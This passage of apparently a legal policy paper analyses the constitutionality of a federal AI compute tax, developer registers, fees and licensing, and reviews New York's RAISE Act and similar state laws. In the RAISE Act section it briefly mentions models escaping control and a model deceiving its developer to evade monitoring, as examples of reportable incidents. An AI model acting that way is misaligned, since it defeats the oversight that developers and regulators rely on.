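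The government would defend a ban on selling chips to unregistered buyers with *Doremus* and *Nigro*, since such a buyer might train without paying the tax. But in *Nigro* the U.S. Supreme Court was protecting a tax on "an elusive subject", and a large cluster is not elusive. Under Epoch's assumptions about Grok 4, each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.7 kilowatts at peak, so the 29,000 chips would draw about 49 megawatts. A utility would notice that load. A developer could use its own generators, as xAI did for Grok 4, but gas turbines are not easy to hide either.

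Most buyers of these chips also have no plans for a taxable run, and may want to render films, forecast the weather or run existing models. The ban would be easier to defend if it covered only bulk sales and anyone could register by filling in a form, because it would then mainly record who had the chips. *Nigro* probably supports that version. If officials could refuse to register a buyer they considered unsafe, the ban would restrict training for reasons unrelated to the tax. It would then be doubtful under *Linder*, and more so if the hobbyists win the home distilling case.

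Courts would probably strike down a requirement for government approval before training, because it is difficult to explain as a way to collect a tax. Licensing may still be good policy, and Smith (2024) argued in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* for licensing AI throughout its life cycle. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the "voluntary" framework in President Trump's June 2026 executive order already "amounts to a de facto licensing regime".

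The government could argue that an application would give the Treasury advance notice of a taxable run, and that a capability test might expose a false return. If a developer reported 8 × 10^25 operations for a model that performed like others trained with 5 × 10^26, an auditor would have a reason to look more closely. These are fair arguments for requiring notice 30 days before a run and for testing suspicious models afterward, but they do not justify requiring a developer who has filed an accurate return and paid the tax to pass a safety test. *Linder* is the closest precedent because McReynolds objected to a similar move from monitoring a taxed activity to deciding how professionals should carry it out. Congress could probably make approval depend on financial conditions, though, such as proof that the developer can pay the tax.

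The home distilling cases bear most directly on a ban on training outside approved sites. The government could argue that the ban would help it collect the tax, because the Treasury could install meters at approved data centers and inspect them regularly. A developer would reply that training already happens in a few conspicuous buildings and that the tax is too new for anyone to have a history of evading it.

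A site rule would still be easier to defend than the ban on home stills. A hobbyist usually has nowhere else to distill, but a developer could move its training to an approved data center or get its own site approved, so most of the taxed activity would continue. The rule would probably survive if the government wins the distilling case broadly, and would be doubtful otherwise. Its chances would also depend on what officials had to approve, because accurate meters help to collect the tax but guards who protect a model from theft do not.

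### Regulating training as commerce

Congress could avoid most of these problems by regulating training under the commerce power. A company that trains a large model buys chips made abroad, often rents computing in another state, and sells the result across the country. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court described economic activity as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities. It asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that an activity, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce. Home-grown marijuana that nobody sells met that test, so a training run that costs $100 million and supports a national business should meet it easily.

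*Lopez*, the school gun case, would not help developers much, because the Court relied on the fact that possessing a gun is not an economic activity. A university or charity that says it trains models only for research would still use the same scarce chips as companies, and if it released a model for free, customers in every state could use it instead of paying a company. A small experiment on a student's own computer would be a harder case, which is one reason to keep the threshold high.

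The health insurance decision could block a rule requiring every business to buy AI safety insurance, because the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy something. But a developer that has chosen to train a large model is already engaged in commerce, so Congress could require it to hire an outside evaluator as a condition of going ahead.

After the Court struck down the tax on grain futures in May 1922, Congress passed similar rules that September as a regulation of interstate commerce, adding findings about how futures trading affected the national grain market. The Court upheld the new law in 1923.

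The commerce power can even support a charge that fails as a tax. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a 19.5 percent coal tax that producers could avoid by joining a federal price code. The Court treated the charge as a way to enforce a valid regulation of commerce, so it did not matter that the tax worked like a penalty. The same reasoning would probably support both the $100 rate and the safety waiver, if Congress could regulate the training directly.

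A federal licensing law for AI would thus have a sound constitutional basis, but Congress would have to pass it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, first published in 2024, discusses what a president could do under laws such as the Defense Production Act and concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing models "would almost certainly require new legislation".

### Why use a tax at all?

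The main political reason for using a tax is that it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, as Faivre and Cen point out, though a safety rule attached to it could violate the Byrd rule. They also stress that the government already knows how to run a tax. The IRS has auditors and can check a developer's return against other records, and companies have accountants who know how to comply. A new safety agency would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

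A tax also requires less agreement about what makes a model safe, because officials have to count operations but don't have to decide which abilities are too dangerous. The tax gives every large developer a reason to train less or to train more efficiently. But a developer who expected to earn more than the tax could pay it, however dangerous the model might be. Faivre and Cen acknowledge this as a general weakness of taxes, since a company may treat the payment as permission.

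The government also gets an advantage in court, because the Anti-Injunction Act generally stops people from suing to block a federal tax before they pay it. A taxpayer with a $500 million bill would usually have to pay and then sue for a refund, as Drexel Furniture did. The Act gives less protection to rules that support a tax. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Supreme Court let a company challenge a reporting rule immediately, even though one of the penalties for breaking it was a tax. A court might therefore rule on the cluster register or the site rule years before it ruled on the compute tax.

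A bill that combines a tax with safety rules should name both the taxing power and the commerce power. The Supreme Court has said that Congress need not recite the power it uses, but when Congress did not do so in the firearms law, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas told the government that efforts to repair the law "must come from Congress, not this Court". Including a few sentences about the interstate market for AI would be much easier than amending the law later.

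If Congress names both powers, its findings about dangerous models could help a challenger argue that the tax is really a penalty. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the tax and the returns in one part of the bill, with revenue as their stated purpose, and the approval rules in another part that relies on the commerce power. It should also say that each part stands if a court strikes down the other. If the tax had to go through reconciliation, the approval rules would probably need a separate bill.

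### Is training a kind of speech?

The commerce power would not save the law if it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes aimed at newspapers. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), it struck down a 2 percent Louisiana tax on advertising receipts that applied only to papers selling more than 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen papers owed the tax, and nearly all of them opposed Senator Huey Long, who controlled the state's politics.

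Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only about a dozen publishers paid. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down the tax without requiring proof of a bad motive. It held that singling out the press, and then a few members of it, gave the state too much power to punish its critics.

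The Minnesota case would be a serious problem for a compute tax if training counted as publishing. It would not be enough to defend the tax by saying that a computing operation has no political content, because paper and ink have none either. The 10^26 threshold would also mean that only a few companies paid the tax, and some of them own chatbots that discuss politics with millions of people.

Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that choosing training data, setting a model's objectives and designing its guardrails are protected editorial decisions. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, where the Supreme Court recognized in 2024 that social media companies make expressive choices when they select and arrange posts. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that an AI output is not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating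 through it. He accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

Courts have not decided whether a language model's output is speech. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first judge to face the question, in 2025, was "not prepared" to hold that it is. The parties then settled. Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs.

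Even if they are, it doesn't follow that every operation used in training is speech. A tax per operation applies equally whether a developer trains on novels or protein structures, and it leaves the choice of data and guardrails to the developer. Salib's comparison with loudspeakers fits this tax better than Barthold's comparison with editing. A court that adopted Salib's comparison would probably uphold the $1 rate if the government showed an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas. The $100 rate would be harder to defend, because it would stop people from making large models at all.

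The safety waiver is the part of the tax most open to a First Amendment challenge. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a sales tax on magazines that exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals, because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it owed the tax. Evaluators would similarly have to read a model's answers to decide whether it qualified for the waiver. The government could defend a test for instructions on making a virus more dangerous, since it has a strong interest in preventing mass death, but it would have much more trouble defending a test for political bias or misinformation.

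The returns could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits what the government can make people say. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a description of their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but according to LawAI, a legal research institute, the judge thought xAI might still win on its free speech claim. xAI has appealed. A private tax return that lists chips and operations is much less vulnerable to this kind of challenge than a public description of training data.

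### Taxing ownership and delegating the rate

Congress should tax the use of chips, not their ownership. Albrecht reads most proposals for a compute tax as taxes on the stock of chips and data centers. A yearly charge for owning a chip could be a direct tax, which Congress would have to apportion among the states by population. Two states with equal populations would then owe the same amount, say $10 million each. If one had 100,000 chips and the other had 100, owners would pay $100 a chip in the first and $100,000 a chip in the second.

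The law is not entirely clear on whether a tax on owning personal property must be apportioned. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), the Supreme Court upheld an unapportioned tax on carriages that closely resembled a tax on owning them. But Roberts wrote in the health insurance case that the Court had continued to treat taxes on personal property as direct. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), which concerned a tax on foreign corporate earnings, the Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax holdings or wealth without apportionment. By contrast, the Court has long treated a tax on a particular use of property as an excise, and performing training operations is such a use.

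Congress would also want someone to adjust the rate as computing became cheaper. It may delegate that job to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a standard for the agency to follow. The Court used that test in 1928 to uphold a law that let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs, and in 1989 it refused to apply a stricter test to taxes.

The latest major decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission sets their contributions each quarter. Congress had not capped the amount, but the Court upheld the system 6–3 because the law let the commission raise only enough to fund the listed programs.

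A compute tax that rose or fell with the published cost of an operation would easily meet this standard. Congress could, for example, tell the Treasury to keep the tax near half the average rental cost and never above $1 per 10^18 operations. A law that let an agency charge whatever it considered necessary to make AI safe would be much riskier. The agency might choose $1 or $100, and a court would struggle to find anything in the statute that ruled out either.

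## A registration fee for AI developers, tested against the cases

Congress would want a registration fee mainly for the register, whereas it would want a tax on training compute partly for the money. If it required every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to register and pay a fee each year, and twelve companies qualified, a $1,000 fee would raise $12,000 a year and a $10 million fee would raise $120 million.

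### Tax, fee or license

Congress could design the payment as a special tax, like the one-dollar tax of 1914. A developer would owe it for being in the business, and the Treasury would keep the register to know who owed it. After paying, the developer could train whatever it liked, and Congress could spend the money on anything.

A user fee would make developers pay for their own supervision. If a federal safety office cost $24 million a year, each of the twelve developers might owe $2 million. But the fee would not give the office authority over developers, so Congress would need another power to supervise them.

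A license is a permission that officials can refuse, even to an applicant who pays and answers every question truthfully. Doctors' "registration" under the Controlled Substances Act has worked this way since 1970, so a scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it is a license. A better test is whether officials can refuse a developer they consider unsafe even though it has paid and filed accurately.

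A truly voluntary program is none of these. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the White House was close to finishing a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, although it was unclear how voluntary the system would be.

### When is a fee really a tax?

A 1952 statute lets federal agencies charge fair fees for their services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used it to charge cable television companies 30 cents a year per subscriber, based on what it cost to regulate them. In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), Justice Douglas wrote for the Supreme Court that a fee normally pays for something the payer has requested, such as permission to run a broadcast station, and gives the payer a benefit others do not share. Much of the FCC's work protected the public,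 and making cable companies pay for that work looked like a tax. He read the statute to allow only charges based on "value to the recipient", so that the Court would not have to decide whether Congress had given an agency its taxing power.

In a companion case about yearly charges on power and gas companies, the U.S. Supreme Court added that a fee must be tied to an application or a specific service, so an agency could not use the 1952 statute to bill a whole industry. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing separately, saw no serious constitutional problem if Congress had authorized such charges.

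Congress authorized fees on pipeline companies in 1986, when it told the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of two safety programs from them. The rate for hazardous liquids was $6.41 a mile, according to a Department of Justice brief, and Mid-America Pipeline received a bill for $53,023.52, which works out to 8,272 miles of pipe. The company argued that Congress had unlawfully delegated its taxing power.

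The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). The Secretary could charge only companies covered by the safety laws and could spend the money only on administering those laws. The Court held that these limits gave enough guidance, whether the charge was a fee or a tax. It now read the 1974 cases as requiring Congress to state clearly when it wants regulated companies to pay for work that mainly benefits others.

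In *Florida Power Light Company v. United States*, a federal appeals court upheld a flat annual fee for nuclear plants. A flat fee is a useful model for AI because it does not require officials to track the hours they spend on each company.

The question of whether a charge is a fee or a tax came up again in the litigation over the FCC's fund for phone and internet subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumers' Research v. FCC* (2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit looked for three features of a fee: the payer owes it because of a voluntary act or in exchange for a benefit of roughly equal value, the agency charges only those it regulates, and the money benefits the payers and not the general public. The court found none of these and called the payments a tax. The Supreme Court upheld the fund in 2025 under the same delegation standard it uses for other laws, so its decision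 did not depend on whether the payments were a fee or a tax.

A $10 million charge for AI supervision would probably be a tax under the Fifth Circuit's standards. The developers being supervised would pay it, but they could not stay in business otherwise, and safety oversight mainly protects other people. Under *Skinner*, whether the charge was a tax would not matter if Congress clearly authorized it and limited it to the cost of the program.

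Whether the charge is a fee or a tax still has some consequences. No agency could impose the $10 million charge under the 1952 statute, because a yearly bill to a whole industry is not a fee in the narrow sense. The ban on taxing exports applies only to taxes. Congress can rely on its taxing power if the charge counts as a tax, but to charge a fee for supervision it needs a power that justifies the supervision.

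Congress's choice of words does not settle whether a charge is a tax or a fee. In 1970 it imposed what it called a registration tax on civil aircraft to recover the cost of federal aviation programs. Massachusetts objected to paying it for a police aircraft but lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. United States* (1978), largely because the charge worked like a user fee.

### $1,000 and $10 million

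The $1,000 charge would be a valid special tax. In *Sonzinsky*, the Supreme Court was satisfied with $4,400 from 22 firearms dealers (about $110,000 in today's money). The AI register would raise only $12,000, but the Court has never set a minimum above zero.

The flat rate would be a bigger problem for anyone who wanted the register to hold useful information. The Treasury would need chip logs and data sizes to calculate a tax per operation. But a developer that performed 2 × 10^26 operations owes the same flat tax as one that performed ten times as many, so the Treasury needs only a name, an address and some evidence that the developer crossed the threshold.

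Suppose Congress also required registered developers to publish a safety plan and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty would do much to help the Treasury find developers that had not paid. An incident report could expose one, but a company avoiding registration is unlikely to file a report. If officials spent $5 million a year reviewing the plans, the review would cost more than 400 times what the tax raised.

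The government would cite *Doremus*. But Justice Day could at least argue that the law in that case helped prevent tax evasion through untaxed resale, and it is hard to think of a similar argument for requiring a safety plan. *Doremus* would better support a rule that data centers must report their largest customers, since some of them might be training models without having registered.

The $10 million charge would not be a penalty either. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million, so the charge would add 2 to 8 percent to that cost. A court would let the Treasury search harder for unregistered developers if each one owed $10 million. But a safety plan would not help the Treasury collect the money, whether the total was $12,000 or $120 million.

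Congress might try to get around this by charging developers $10 million and reducing the fee to $1,000 for those with an approved plan. But the extra $9,999,000 would look like a fine for not having the plan. The same objection applies to waiving a compute tax for models that pass a safety test.

The table shows how the register's possible duties would probably fare.

| Duty attached to the register | $1,000 tax alone | $10 million tax alone | Commerce power, with any fee or none |
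|---|---|---|---|
| Developer gives its name, address and proof of crossing the threshold | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Data centers report their largest customers | Probably valid | Valid | Valid |
| Developer publishes a safety plan | Probably invalid | Probably invalid | Valid, subject to free speech limits |
| Developer reports safety incidents within 72 hours | Probably invalid | Probably invalid | Valid |
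| Officials may refuse to register an unsafe developer | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

### The same register under the commerce power

Training a large model is well within the commerce power, so Congress could require developers to register without charging them or explaining how each question on the form helped to collect money. If a later Congress cut the fee to zero, the register would keep its constitutional basis, unlike the silencer register. Congress has required companies that sell securities to the public to register them since the 1930s, and it does so under the commerce power, not as a way to collect the filing fee.

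The dispute over the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required millions of small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, shows why the choice of power matters. The government defended the law partly under the taxing power, arguing that the information would be useful to tax officials. A federal judge in Alabama rejected that argument in 2024, along with an argument based on the commerce power, but an appeals court upheld the law under the commerce power in December 2025. An AI register should be easier to defend on that ground, because some of those small companies did no business at all, while a developer that performs 10^26 operations has spent heavily on chips and electricity.

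The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest thing to a federal license in Congress. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not deploy its model "in interstate or foreign commerce" and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill includes no tax. Its reference to commerce shows that the sponsors were relying on the commerce power, a basis the Texas judge could not find in the firearms rules.

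### New York's register

States have the police power, so *Linder* does not limit them. A state can require AI developers to register because its legislators think AI is dangerous, and it can fine them openly instead of disguising the fine as a tax.

New York has done this in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

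The act covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by splitting one run into two.

Only "large" frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it covers a San Francisco company whose chatbot New Yorkers use.

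The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the act's registration section, forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement and paying their share of the costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices and contacts. It must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company if it is privately held, or at least 50 percent if it is publicly traded. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model is transferred. The state publishes a list of companies that have filed.

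The section sets no dollar amount. The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of running the program among the large developers "in pro rata shares", but the legislature did not specify whether the shares should be equal or depend on something like revenue. If the program cost $6 million a year and twelve companies paid equally, each would owe $500,000.

The section creates a register with a supervision fee, although it is worded as a ban on operating without registering. It gives officials no grounds for rejecting an accurate statement from a developer they consider reckless. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to its unpaid share. A full year of the daily penalties, $365,000, would be less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

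The act's safety rules carry larger fines. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping control.

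Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can qualify even if nobody was hurt, for example if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

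The attorney general can seek fines only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework commits a violation. Smaller companies above the compute threshold also have to report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

New York is still building its AI oversight office, which made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

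Two New York legislators want to go further. Their bill, described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026), would let the state limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. It would also require examinations by state-licensed experts, and would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they had not released a product. Congress could not impose such a limit on computing power as a supporting rule for a tax, because the limit would have nothing to do with how much tax anyone owed.

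### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, caps fines at $1 million per violation, and has no paid register. It also protects employees who report dangers.

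Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, likewise requires safety frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, it will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. No other state required such audits when the governor signed the bill in July 2026.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to begin with reports, but a company can report a danger accurately and still do little about it.

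### What limits the states

Under the First Amendment, a state rule that makes companies publish something is easier to challenge than one that makes them file it privately. The Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. New York's list of names and owners contains only facts, while a framework that explains which risks a company considers catastrophic involves more judgment and so is easier to challenge. New York could answer that the company chooses its own methods and that the risks are physical.

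A state also may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it far more than the local benefits justify. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs were in other states. The ruling helps New York, which applies the same rules to companies wherever they are. The exemption for academic research is a weak point because it covers only colleges "in New York State", but few universities train models this large, and a court could remove the exemption without striking down the act. A New York order limiting a training run in Texas would be much harder to defend, especially if the developer had not offered the model to anyone in New York.

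State law limits the fee itself. New York's highest court held in 1976 that a village's fees for processing zoning applications had to be reasonably related to the cost. The AI assessment should pass that test because it covers only the program's expenses. If the department collected $10 million from each of twelve developers for a $6 million program, the other $114 million would be an unauthorized tax. In California, a new tax needs a two-thirds vote of each house of the legislature. Since 2010 the state constitution has treated most charges as taxes, with exceptions such as one for reasonable regulatory costs.

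The greatest threat to these laws is preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that the order might lead to federal opposition. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute.

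Congress has been reluctant to pass that statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the same bill that cut the silencer tax. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In early November, StateScoop quoted an advocate for state legislation who still cited the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to act.

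The House draft's combination of federal duties and a bar on state laws is sounder than a moratorium alone. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because Congress may regulate private parties but not give orders to state legislatures. A bill that sets rules for developers and frees them from conflicting state rules fits that principle. The draft's wording might still leave New York something to enforce, since the state could argue that a duty to report an incident involving a released model does not target development. As in the liquor license cases of the 1860s, a federal tax on the same companies would not by itself override New York's RAISE Act.
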